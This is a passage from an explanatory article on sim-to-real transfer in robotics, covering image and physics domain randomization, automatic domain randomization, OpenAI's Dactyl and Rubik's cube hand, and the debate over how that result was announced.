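Sadeghi and Levine applied the idea to a quadrotor that had to avoid walls and furniture indoors using one ordinary camera. Their network divides the picture into a grid of 41 × 41 cells and predicts, for each cell, how safe it would be to fly in that direction. It first learned the easier task of judging whether an obstacle lay within a metre in each direction. They then placed the simulated drone at random spots and recorded how close it came to obstacles when flown in each of the 1,681 directions, returning it to exactly the same spot before each trial, which is possible only in a simulator.

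A collision-avoidance policy for a quadrotor was trained in nine simulated hallways and evaluated in three others, all with random textures, lighting and furniture. The real quadrotor still hit some obstacles, but it did better than the baseline methods. However, collision avoidance tolerates small errors, because a slightly wrong heading usually does no harm.

Tobin and colleagues tested whether the method was accurate enough for precise work. They trained detectors for eight geometric solids and ran them on 480 webcam photographs, some with clutter and some with the target partly hidden. The average error was about 1.5 cm, comparable to conventional single-camera methods. In simulation the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so part of the reality gap remained. The table's height was fixed, which made the problem effectively two-dimensional. A robot using two of the detectors picked up the right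 object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell sharply when the program used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With 1,000 sets of textures, training on 10,000 pictures worked about as well as training on 1,000. They concluded that when pictures are scarce, varying the textures helps more than varying the objects' positions.

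Leaving distractors out of the training images raised the error only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm in photographs of the object alone, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm in photographs with distractors. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error for a lone object from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Removing the random noise made almost no difference.

### The vision model for the Rubik's cube

The clearest evidence that image randomization can be indispensable comes from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). A vision network estimates the cube's position, orientation and face angles from pictures taken by three cameras, and a separate policy controls the fingers. The researchers trained the vision network only on synthetic pictures, once with randomization and once without.

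| Training | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, real | Top-face error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With randomization | 6.52° | 7.81° | 6.47 mm | 15.92° |
| Without randomization | 3.95° | 128.83° | 69.40 mm | 85.33° |

On real pictures, the network trained without randomization did no better than chance at judging the cube's orientation and hardly better than chance at judging the angle of its top face. Random guesses are wrong by about 126.5° on average for orientation and 90° for the face angle. In simulation, this network had a lower orientation error than the one trained with randomization, probably because its pictures all looked alike, which made the task easier.

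Akkaya and colleagues also trained vision networks with automatic domain randomization, an algorithm that widens the ranges as the network improves. It set the ranges for the distance of the lights, how metallic and glossy the materials looked, and the noise added to the picture. Across three successively wider sets of ranges, the error on real pictures of the cube fell from 8.93° to 8.44° to 7.48° in orientation, and from 7.61 to 7.30 to 6.24 mm in position. The orientation error in simulation rose from 5.02° to 15.76° because the synthetic pictures were getting harder, so the network with the lowest simulated orientation error did worst on real pictures.

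Training time also grew, from 21 to 75 hours, so longer training may explain part of the improvement. The network in the table is a fairer comparison because it trained for a similar time, 76 hours, on ranges chosen by hand. Compared with it, the widest automatic ranges reduced the real error by only 0.33° in orientation and 0.23 mm in position, and by about 2° for the top face.

Randomization can't recover information that the camera doesn't capture. The centre sticker of an ordinary cube looks the same after every quarter turn, so a single picture can't show how far a face has turned in total. The team cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the turns visible, but reading the faces was still a weakness. Over ten trials with each method, the same control policy completed an average of 26.8 moves when the face angles came from sensors inside the cube, and 12.8 when they came from the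 cameras.

### Translating images and rebuilding scenes

Engineers can make simulated and real images look more alike instead of making the network tolerate many appearances. A review by He and Xu covers the main systems for matching the images.

In GraspGAN, one network alters simulated images to look like photographs, while a second is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. Each network improves by competing with the other. The grasping network then learns from the altered images. The method requires real images.

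RCAN works in the opposite direction. The simulator renders the same scene in a randomized style and in a plain, standard one, and a network learns to convert the first into the second. On the real robot, this network converts each photograph into the plain style before the grasping policy receives it, as if the photograph were one more randomized rendering. RCAN is the grasping system mentioned earlier, which improved with 5,000 real practice grasps until it did about as well as a system trained on 580,000 real ones.

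More recent systems rebuild the real scene inside the simulator. SplatSim fits small, soft-edged coloured blobs, called Gaussian splats, to images of the scene and can then draw it from new viewpoints. RialTo scans the scene into a model with working doors and drawers and imports some real demonstrations. It then uses reinforcement learning in that model to make the robot's behaviour more robust, and transfers the result back to the real robot.

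| Approach | What it needs from the real setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized textures (Tobin and colleagues) | Rough position of the camera | 38 of 40 grasps in clutter |
| GraspGAN | Real images | Up to 50 times less real data |
| RCAN | Nothing at first; optionally 5,000 grasps | 70% of grasps, then 91% |
| SplatSim | Images of the scene | 86.25% success, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data |
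| RialTo | A scan and some demonstrations | Over 67 percentage points more robust than imitation alone |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these results, but the effort each method requires is easier to compare. Randomization needs little information about any particular room, so one trained network can serve many. A reconstruction closely matches one place, and someone has to scan each new place. Scanning is reasonable for a robot that stays at one workbench, but much less so for one that has to work in thousands of homes. According to He and Xu, reconstruction has largely displaced the kind of image translation that GraspGAN introduced.

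### Which variations help vision-language-action models?

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. Developers usually build one from networks already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations.

In a study from March 2026, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much each kind of randomization helps such a model. They trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as stacking two bowls or pressing a bell, and ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. Averaging their results over the five tasks gives these success rates:

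| What varied in training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distractors | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The two spatial factors helped most, although the camera moved by at most 1 cm and the table by at most 3 cm up or down. The benefit appeared even in the plainest real setting, which had a white background, normal lighting and familiar objects, so unfamiliar scenery can't explain it. There, the model trained without variation pressed the bell in 1 of 20 trials, and the model trained with varied table heights pressed it in 14. A likely explanation is that a model trained with one fixed geometry can repeat nearly the same reach every time, which fails if the real table or camera is slightly out of place.

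Table height, the most useful single factor in the study, changes both the image and the correct movement, since a higher table requires a higher reach. The model therefore has to use the picture to guide its hand as well as ignore irrelevant details.

Appearance still mattered once the geometry varied. In the bowl task, varying table height, camera position and background together gave 60% success, compared with 49.6% for table height alone. Distractors remained the hardest real-world condition. When striking a block with a hammer, the model failed all 60 trials with distractors, even after training with all five factors.

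Jin and colleagues compared randomizing settings once per episode with randomizing them at every simulation step. Randomizing at every step raised the average real-world success rate from 21% to 27% for camera position and from 15% to 21% for backgrounds, but only from 13% to 14% for lighting. They kept table height and distractors constant within each episode because changing them midway could make the planned movement impossible.

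They attribute the gain to preventing the model from memorizing a static scene. The gain may also come from the greater number of backgrounds. With 100 demonstrations per task, choosing a random background once per episode produces at most 100 per task, far fewer than the 1,000 sets of textures that Tobin and colleagues needed. A bell demonstration lasts about 85 steps, so choosing a new background at every step can produce thousands. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

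Realistic rendering also mattered. With all five factors varying, the average real-world success rate was 38% with high-quality ray tracing, which follows the paths of simulated light, 30% with a coarser version, and 15% with a standard fast renderer. Jin and colleagues call the gain from coarser to high-quality ray tracing marginal, but in the cup-placing task it raised success from 23% to 41%. A fast renderer omits reflected light and soft shadows, and randomizing the colour of a lamp doesn't add them. Tobin and colleagues succeeded with a fast, unrealistic renderer, but their network only had to locate simple solids and was trained on far more textures.

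Reinforcement learning in simulation, starting from a slightly different version of the model, also raised average real-world success, from 5.6% to 33.4% without randomization and to 42.8% with it. Training this way in a single unvaried simulator achieved nearly as much as all five randomizations did for a model that only imitated demonstrations.

### Kitchens, homes and 150,000 scenes

Newer projects vary whole rooms. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (October 2026) trained a vision-language-action model for a wheeled, two-armed robot entirely on simulated kitchens. Their program varies the layout, furniture and materials of the walls, floors and cabinets. It chooses from 80 kinds of mug and 40 kinds of bowl, and starts the robot anywhere it fits. The lighting ranges from warm to cold and from about a third of normal brightness to nearly three times normal. The main dataset contains about 200,000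 simulated demonstrations, or 2,778 hours of robot activity.

Baik and Lee compared this model with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that they fine-tuned on real demonstrations from a mock kitchen. They measured how much of each task the robot completed. In the unchanged mock kitchen, π0.5 with 200 demonstrations per task scored 67.8%, and the simulation-trained model scored 54.4%. When they changed the backgrounds and lighting, π0.5 fell to about 47%, while the simulation-trained model stayed at about 54%.

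Moving to new rooms made a larger difference. In a pantry, π0.5 completed 21.3% of the steps and the simulation-trained model completed about 57%. In a real home, π0.5 completed 29% and the simulation-trained model about 58%. The simulation-trained model fully completed the task in 9 of 20 attempts in the home, and π0.5 in none. Two hundred demonstrations from one kitchen contain real light and textures but very few viewpoints and layouts.

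Image randomization explains only part of the success. Baik and Lee also trained the model to answer roughly a million questions about simulated scenes, and added recordings of its own attempts in other simulated homes to the training data. Removing either addition reduced performance. They didn't test each randomization factor separately, so their results support broad variation but don't show which parts of it matter.

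The same caution applies to FetchMan, a method for teaching a humanoid to walk to an object and pick it up. Adrien (2026), in *Ce robot a appris dans 150 000 mondes virtuels*, reports that the robot first imitated synthetic demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning, using more than 150,000 simulated scenes. The researchers turned to reinforcement learning because adding more demonstrations had eventually brought little improvement. With no further training, a real Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in 73.3% of trials in scenes it hadn't encountered. The article gives no result for a smaller number of scenes, so it doesn't show how much their variety contributed.

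### Do pretrained networks and depth reduce the need?

Pretraining on real photographs exposes a network to real light and texture, so the network needs fewer synthetic pictures, but those pictures still need to vary. Tobin and colleagues got fairly accurate results from 5,000 pictures when they started with a pretrained network, though with enough pictures a network trained from scratch did nearly as well. The model that Jin and colleagues tested contains two vision networks pretrained on very large image collections, yet without randomization it succeeded in only 7% of real trials. Some of those failures were probably spatial, since a robot can't learn the height of a particular table from pretraining on photographs.

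Using depth is a more direct way to avoid differences in appearance, because the distance to a bowl doesn't depend on its colour. *Point Bridge* (Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the picture with a small set of points in three-dimensional space. On the real robot, pretrained networks identify and outline the objects mentioned in the instruction. Another network estimates depth from a pair of cameras, and the system selects 128 points on each object. In simulation, the points come from the object models.

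A policy trained only on simulated points succeeded in 68 of 90 real trials across three tasks involving bowls, mugs and plates. Policies trained on simulated images failed completely in the same test, where the real tables, backgrounds and lighting looked very different from the simulated ones.

Depth also has a reality gap. When Haldar and colleagues used an ordinary depth camera, which handles shiny objects poorly, successes fell to 40 of 90. They fell to 25 when the simulated points covered all sides of each object, because a real camera captures only the side facing it. The team therefore simulated the camera's view and added random errors of about 1 cm to the points. They also found that varying the viewpoint in training made exact camera alignment less important. Training with depth therefore still requires randomizing viewpoint and sensor noise, though not textures and lamps.

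The approach also discards most of the scene, which limits it in cluttered places. The extra processing slows the robot to five decisions a second, compared with fifteen for the image policies. The approach relies on the pretrained networks to find the right objects, so if they pick out the wrong bowl, the robot reaches for it.

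## How did randomized physics train a real robot hand?

Randomizing physics, unlike randomizing images, can change which action is correct. Two projects involving OpenAI tested whether a policy can cope with this on real machines. In one, a robot arm pushed a puck, and in the other, a robot hand turned a block.

### Pushing a puck under unknown physics

Peng and colleagues randomized their simulated arm over very wide ranges. Each link had between a quarter and four times its default mass, and joint damping ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the default. The simulated puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2) and had a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 5. The arm normally received a new command every 0.04 seconds, but the simulator lengthened each interval by a random amount that averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. The team did little calibration,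 and the joints of the real and simulated arms followed clearly different paths when given the same commands.

An earlier method trained one network to estimate the physical parameters and passed the estimates to the policy, which required engineers to decide in advance which parameters matter. Peng and colleagues instead used an *LSTM*, a recurrent network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. The memory receives the current state and the previous action, which together show how the arm and puck respond to commands. The target position contains no information about the physics, so it bypasses the memory. Training used about 100 million steps, or 46 days of continuous pushing, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in eight hours.

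A trial succeeded if the puck, which has a radius of 6.5 cm, ended within 7 cm of the target.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with LSTM memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, with the last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

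Randomization raised the memoryless policy's success rate from zero to two thirds, so a single robust way of pushing can succeed in most trials. The LSTM did better still, which suggests that it adapted, but there were too few trials to be certain how large the gain was.

The team also trained LSTM policies with one property held fixed. Success on the real robot fell from 89% with every property randomized to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed interval between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Timing and sensing errors therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as mass and friction. The fully randomized policy still succeeded in 91% of trials when the team attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the real puck, which reduced the friction and made the contact irregular.

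### A hand that turns a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a robot that is much harder to control. Its system, which OpenAI named Dactyl, controls the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. Twenty motors in the hand's base move the joints by pulling on tendons. If the hand holds a block badly, the block falls out and the trial ends, whereas a badly pushed puck stays on the table, where the arm can push it again.

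A block about the size of the robot's palm rests on the hand, which has to turn it to a target orientation. Once the block is within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target, the program sets a new one. The trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target, or reaches 50 targets, and the score is the number of targets reached.

The policy receives 22 numbers that give the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the target. Motion-capture cameras track markers on the fingertips. Either markers on the block or a vision network trained on randomized images supplies the block's position and orientation. The policy doesn't use the hand's own touch or joint-angle sensors. Each touch sensor measures the pressure of a fluid inside the fingertip, which also changes with temperature and air pressure, and the simulator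 couldn't reproduce these readings. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), the project's announcement, reports that a few sensors the simulator could model worked better than a richer set it couldn't.

Every 80 milliseconds, the policy picks one of 11 possible changes of angle for each of the 20 controls. If $d_t$ is the angle between the block's orientation and the target, the reward is

$$r_t=d_t-d_{t+1},$$

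plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. Turning the block from 90 degrees away to within the tolerance earns about 1.2 in total, whatever route it takes, so rocking it back and forth gains nothing. A drop cancels the bonuses for four targets.

The policy is an LSTM, like the one for the arm. The training algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, while limiting how much each update changes the policy. The simulations ran on 6,144 processor cores and produced about two years of experience per hour.

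### A critic with access to the true state

PPO uses a second network, the *critic* or value network, to predict the return from the current situation, then checks whether an action turned out better than predicted. The real robot never runs the critic, so the critic can use information available only in the simulator. Dactyl's critic received 85 noise-free numbers, including every joint's angle and speed and the block's velocity. Unlike the arm's critic, it didn't receive the true masses and friction.

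Suppose the block is slipping, but the policy can't yet distinguish this from a block at rest. A critic with the same information predicts the average return of the two cases. When the block falls, the return is much lower than predicted, and training discourages the last action even if no action could have saved the block. A critic that receives the block's velocity predicts a low return before the fall, so training discourages the action less.

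Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove a version of this argument. They bound the error left after a given amount of training. With an ordinary critic, the bound contains extra terms for situations that the policy's memory fails to distinguish, and giving the critic the true state removes those terms. The proof covers only critics that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, a much simpler class than neural networks.

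Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). They trained an arm to pick up, push and reposition a block using camera images, while the critic used the true state. The real arm succeeded in all five trials of each task. When the critic also used images, the arm failed all 15 trials. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that the camera could see almost the whole workspace, so very little was hidden. The experiment therefore shows that giving the critic the true state makes it easier to learn from images, but it is weaker evidence that this helps a robot learn to cope with hidden information.

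Giving the critic the true state in place of the policy's information can also mislead training. A hand that has learned how heavy the block is should do better than one that hasn't, even if both hold the block the same way, but a critic that uses only the current state predicts the same return for both. Lambrechts and colleagues note that earlier work proved this biases the policy's updates and proposed a critic that takes both the state and the policy's history. The critics for the arm and for Dactyl had memories, which should reduce the bias. Andrychowicz and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary critic, so the critic's contribution to Dactyl's performance is unknown.

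### Dactyl's ranges and the missing effects

Unlike Peng and colleagues, the Dactyl team calibrated the simulator first. They recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted 264 parameters until the joint angles matched as closely as possible. They then randomized many of the physical properties around the calibrated values:

| Property | Range or typical variation |
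|---|---|
| Block dimensions | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default |
| Masses of the block and the hand's links | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3.0 times |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Joint limits | standard deviation of 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, along each axis | standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² |

Most of these ranges are much narrower than those used for the arm. The highest friction is less than twice the lowest, whereas the puck's highest friction was fifty times its lowest.

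No setting of these parameters could reproduce some of the real hand's behaviour, so the team added several effects to the simulator. One was *backlash*, slack in the tendons that a motor has to take up after reversing direction before the joint moves. The simulator tracked the slack in each joint and weakened the commands accordingly, and the amount of slack varied from episode to episode. Each motor also had a 50% chance of responding one step (80 milliseconds) late for a whole episode. Fingertip markers sometimes disappeared for a second, and a marker's reading froze when the block or another finger came too close to it.

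The simulator also treated all bodies as rigid, so it left out the soft rubber of the fingertips and the stretching of the tendons. The team didn't try to model these effects, but applied small random forces to the block so that the policy would learn to recover from movements it hadn't caused.

Researchers still use much the same randomizations. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) varies friction and motor gains from 0.5 to 2 times their defaults, delays the object's measured position by up to 150 milliseconds, and drops 3% of the readings. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) gradually introduces random forces and hidden markers during training.

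### Removing the randomizations

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies, one with all the randomizations and four with some or all of them removed. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand, using motion capture to track the block. They later tested observation noise again, using cameras instead of motion capture to track the block.

| Training | Block tracking | Mean targets in a row | Median | Range |
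|---|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | Markers | 18.8 | 13 | 1–50 |
| No observation noise | Markers | 15.1 | 8.5 | 1–45 |
| No physics randomization | Markers | 3.5 | 2 | 1–7 |
| No unmodelled effects | Markers | 3.5 | 2 | 0–16 |
| No randomizations | Markers | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |
| All randomizations | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 | 1–46 |
| No observation noise | Cameras | 5.9 | 3.5 | 0–20 |

The team alternated among the five marker-tracked policies, so gradual wear on the hand is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Removing either the physics randomization or the unmodelled effects eliminated most of the performance. Even the best policy did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was the maximum, 50.

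The result for observation noise is less clear. With markers, the difference between medians of 13 and 8.5 is small compared with the spread of the trials. Motion capture is very precise, so the policy's inputs contained little noise. The drop was larger with cameras, which fits this explanation because the vision network's estimates were less accurate.

The comparison shows that a calibrated simulator, a policy with memory and large-scale training weren't enough for this hand without randomization. All five policies had these advantages, so the experiment doesn't show whether randomization would have been enough without them, or whether wide randomization ranges could have replaced the calibration.

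It also doesn't show which of the unmodelled effects mattered. Adding backlash makes the simulator more accurate as well as more varied, so the drop from 13 to 2 is partly evidence that better modelling helps. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) isolates one disturbance to the commands. It trains its controller, *TeleDexter*, with random action masking, which makes simulated joints sometimes follow out-of-date commands. Without the masking, performance fell substantially on all three real tasks tested.

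Each row for Dactyl also represents only one trained policy. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later block-turning project, found that policies trained with identical randomization but different random seeds performed quite differently on a real hand. Chance in training is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 13 to 0, but it could easily explain the difference between 13 and 8.5.

Other robots may need less randomization. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that a four-legged robot walked at several speeds and with several gaits using a policy trained without randomized dynamics.

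### Did the hand learn to adapt?

The Dactyl team also trained policies without memory, using all the randomizations. On the real hand, the policy with memory achieved a median of 13 consecutive successful rotations and a mean of 18.8. A memoryless policy trained with a recurrent critic achieved a median of 3.5 and a mean of 4.7, and one whose critic also lacked memory achieved a median of 3 and a mean of 4.6. The memoryless policies often got stuck until time ran out. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of randomizations because the team tested these policies at different times, and the hand may have changed in between.

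The simulation results help explain the difference. Without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well. OpenAI reports that with randomization, memory roughly doubled the number of rotations, as one would expect if the policy used it to adapt to varying physics.

After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell in 80% of cases from the LSTM's internal numbers whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although its dimensions varied by at most 5% either way. The LSTM's memory therefore held information about the hidden physics, as an adaptive policy would need, but the test doesn't show that the policy used this information to choose its actions. Some real trials ended soon after they began, and the researchers suggest that the policy may have misjudged some property of the hand or block.

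### The cost of preparing for so many hands

Learning to turn the block in the unrandomized simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience, or an hour and a half of computing. Reaching the same performance with all the randomizations took about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours of computing. Most of the extra training was needed to handle the varied physics.

The real hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downward, so the team made the task easier by training a policy with that joint locked. The median on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5, while the average in simulation barely changed, from 43.4 to 44.2. Avoiding a movement that transferred badly appears to have helped a lot, although the team ran the two sets of trials at different times.

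The randomizations also worked for an eight-sided prism after further training with that shape, but the median fell to 5 rotations in a row. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few. The researchers suspected this was because they hadn't randomized any of the simulator's settings for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small flaws in the hand, such as screw holes.

Researchers had spent months manually tuning the randomization ranges to one particular robot hand. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the same block-turning policy in 2019, after changes to the equipment, its median number of consecutive successes fell from 13 to 2.

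## What does automatic domain randomization add?

After changes to the robot hand and the rest of the equipment in 2019, the block-turning policy's mean score fell from 18.8 to 4.0. The old method would have required manually tuning the randomization ranges again. Automatic domain randomization (ADR), which Akkaya and colleagues introduced that year, instead uses an algorithm to set every range during training.

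### Moving one edge at a time

Training starts in a single simulator, set to values measured on the real hand, so every range has zero width. About half of the simulated episodes are ordinary ones, in which the program draws every parameter from its current range. The other half test the edges of the ranges:

1. The program picks one parameter at random, and one end of its range.
2. It fixes the parameter at that end and draws all the others from their ranges.
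3. It runs the policy and adds the number of successes to a list for that end.
4. When the list holds 240 results, the program averages them and empties the list.
5. If the average is 20 or more, the end moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the end moves inward by 0.02. Otherwise it stays put.

The policy learns from both kinds of episode, so the tests don't waste any experience.

Take the friction of the block, written as a multiple of its measured value, and suppose the program averages four results instead of 240. The range starts as the single value 1.00. Four episodes at the upper end give 26, 18, 24 and 20 successes. The average is 22, so the range becomes 1.00 to 1.02. Much later it has grown to 0.94 to 1.10. Four episodes at 1.10 now average 14, so the upper end stays where it is. Four at 0.94 average 9, so the lower end retreats to 0.96. (The real program applied its steps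 to the logarithm of the friction, which for small changes is nearly the same thing.)

The two ends of a range move independently, so it can extend further in one direction than the other. Engineers still choose the list of parameters, the two thresholds and the step size. After the first calibration, the procedure uses no data from the real hand. A range therefore widens because the policy can handle more variation, whether or not controlling the real hand requires it.

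ADR can't widen a range for an effect that the simulator leaves out. To cover some of these effects, the team added a source of structured disturbance, the *random network adversary*. At the start of each episode the program creates a small neural network with random weights. The network receives the positions of the fingertips and the block, and its output is mixed into the policy's commands:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}}.$$

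The random network also pushes and twists the block. ADR sets $\alpha$ and the strength of the pushes like any other parameter. The team also tried adversaries that learned to make the policy fail, as Pinto and colleagues had done, but random networks gave better transfer between simulators. Akkaya and colleagues think this is because random networks are more diverse. Irpan (2019), a robotics researcher who reviewed the project on his blog, found the result odd and suspected that a trained adversary is simply hard to tune.

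### Measuring the amount of randomization

Akkaya and colleagues summarize the widths of all the ranges in one number, the *ADR entropy*. For $d$ parameters, where parameter $i$ ranges from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, it is the average natural logarithm of the width:

$$\mathcal H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right).$$

Doubling the width of every range adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the entropy. An entropy of zero means the geometric average of the widths is 1, in whatever units the program uses, so negative values are ordinary and entropies from programs with different units aren't comparable. Entropy is also only a rough guide to difficulty, as *DeXtreme* points out, because a wide range for one parameter may be much harder to handle than an equally wide range for another.

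### The block on the real hand

The team compared ADR with the manual ranges from 2018, running each policy ten times on the real hand. As before, a trial could reach at most 50 successes. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from a single ADR run, while XL and XXL come from longer runs on more computers.

| Training | Time | Entropy | Mean, simulated | Mean, real | Median, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
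| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | longer | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | longer | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fair comparison is between the manual-range policy and the large ADR policy, because both had the same training time, computing power and network. Their medians on the real hand were 1 and 11.5, respectively. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, but the simulated test used the manual ranges, so that policy had trained on nearly the same conditions.

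However, nobody had retuned the manual ranges for the modified hand. In 2018, on the hand they were tuned for, they gave a median of 13. At equal training time, ADR therefore came close to the result of months of manual tuning, without that tuning. Only the XXL policy clearly beat the 2018 result, and it was erratic, with six trials reaching 41 or more and the other four ending at 13 or fewer.

To estimate an entropy for the manual policy, the team froze it and let ADR adjust the ranges around it until the ranges stopped changing. This gives an upper bound of −0.348 on the manual policy's entropy. The XXL policy's entropy is at least 0.741 higher, so its ranges were at least $e^{0.741}\approx2.1$ times as wide on geometric average. For a sliding-friction range of average width, the highest friction would be about 4.4 times the lowest under XXL and at most twice the lowest under manual training.

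Wider ranges may not fully explain the improvement. The medium policy had higher entropy than the manual one but did about equally badly on the real hand. Within the ADR run, entropy and training time rose together, so comparing snapshots can't separate their effects. The ADR runs also included the random network adversary, which was not among the 2018 randomizations.

### Does the gradual widening matter?

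ADR might help only by finding good ranges, which engineers could then reuse in ordinary training, or the gradual increase in difficulty might matter too. To find out, Akkaya and colleagues trained four new policies from scratch, each with its ranges fixed at the final values from the small, medium, large or XL policy. They compared them with a fresh ADR run of the same length.

The ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than the policies trained on fixed ranges, which took longer to train the wider their ranges were. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, a policy trained from scratch would never begin to learn, because it would almost never earn a reward. They measured the scores in simulation, on the manual ranges from 2018. The test therefore supports gradual widening as a way to learn faster, but it doesn't show that a policy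 trained for long enough on fixed wide ranges would do worse on a real hand.

### Turning a Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to handle than a block because its moving parts can jam. When one face is partly turned, the faces next to it lock. The simulated cube had 26 pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. It jammed far too easily with perfectly cubic pieces, so the team rounded their edges, as manufacturers do. They calibrated the cube's physics only roughly and relied on ADR for the rest.

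A standard program, Kociemba's solver, works out which faces to turn. The learned policy only has to carry out each step, which is either flipping the cube to bring another face to the top or turning the top face by 90 degrees. The rewards were the same as for the block. Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and added up to about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

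In each policy's ten trials, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it by a fixed sequence. This is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled cube and is easier to set up. The full sequence has 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Twenty-six quarter turns is the most any position can need, and almost all positions need fewer. Reaching 22 steps counted as half the scramble, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns. In all but the last row, sensors built into a modified cube reported the angles of its faces over Bluetooth, while cameras tracked its position and orientation.

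| Training | Face angles from | Mean steps | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | Sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

At equal training time, ADR gained only two steps over manual ranges. Most of the progress came in the following months, when the team also improved the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the network. When they changed the network, they trained the new one to copy the old one's actions to avoid losing progress. Making these changes during training was practical, but because of them we can't tell how much of the final result ADR produced. The XL and XXL policies had nearly the same entropy, 0.467 and 0.479, so wider ranges explain little of the difference between them.

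With only ten trials, the percentages are also sensitive to small differences in performance. In the best row, one trial stopped at 42 steps, one short of the full scramble. Two of the six trials that reached the halfway mark of 22 steps stopped exactly there, and a seventh stopped at 21.

Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy hadn't been trained on any of these conditions, but it still managed several flips and turns under each. They didn't measure how much worse it did.

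### The dispute over the announcement

OpenAI published the result in October 2019 as *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, and an argument about its presentation began within days. In The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the video and blog post had led many people to believe the system had learned which faces to turn. He also complained that the video didn't make the Bluetooth sensors obvious, and that the hand at its best solved only 20% of fully scrambled cubes. The Washington Post corrected its story to explain that the research concerned handling the cube, not solving the puzzle. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) quotes Marcus as calling the work itself impressive and proposing a title about "manipulating" a cube.

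Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism "bad faith", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI*. OpenAI had a good defence on the solver. The announcement by Akkaya and colleagues named Kociemba's algorithm and gave both success rates, and Liang and Kurenkov confirm in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the post and the paper both disclosed the use of an existing solver. But Irpan notes that the video's narration never mentioned the solver.

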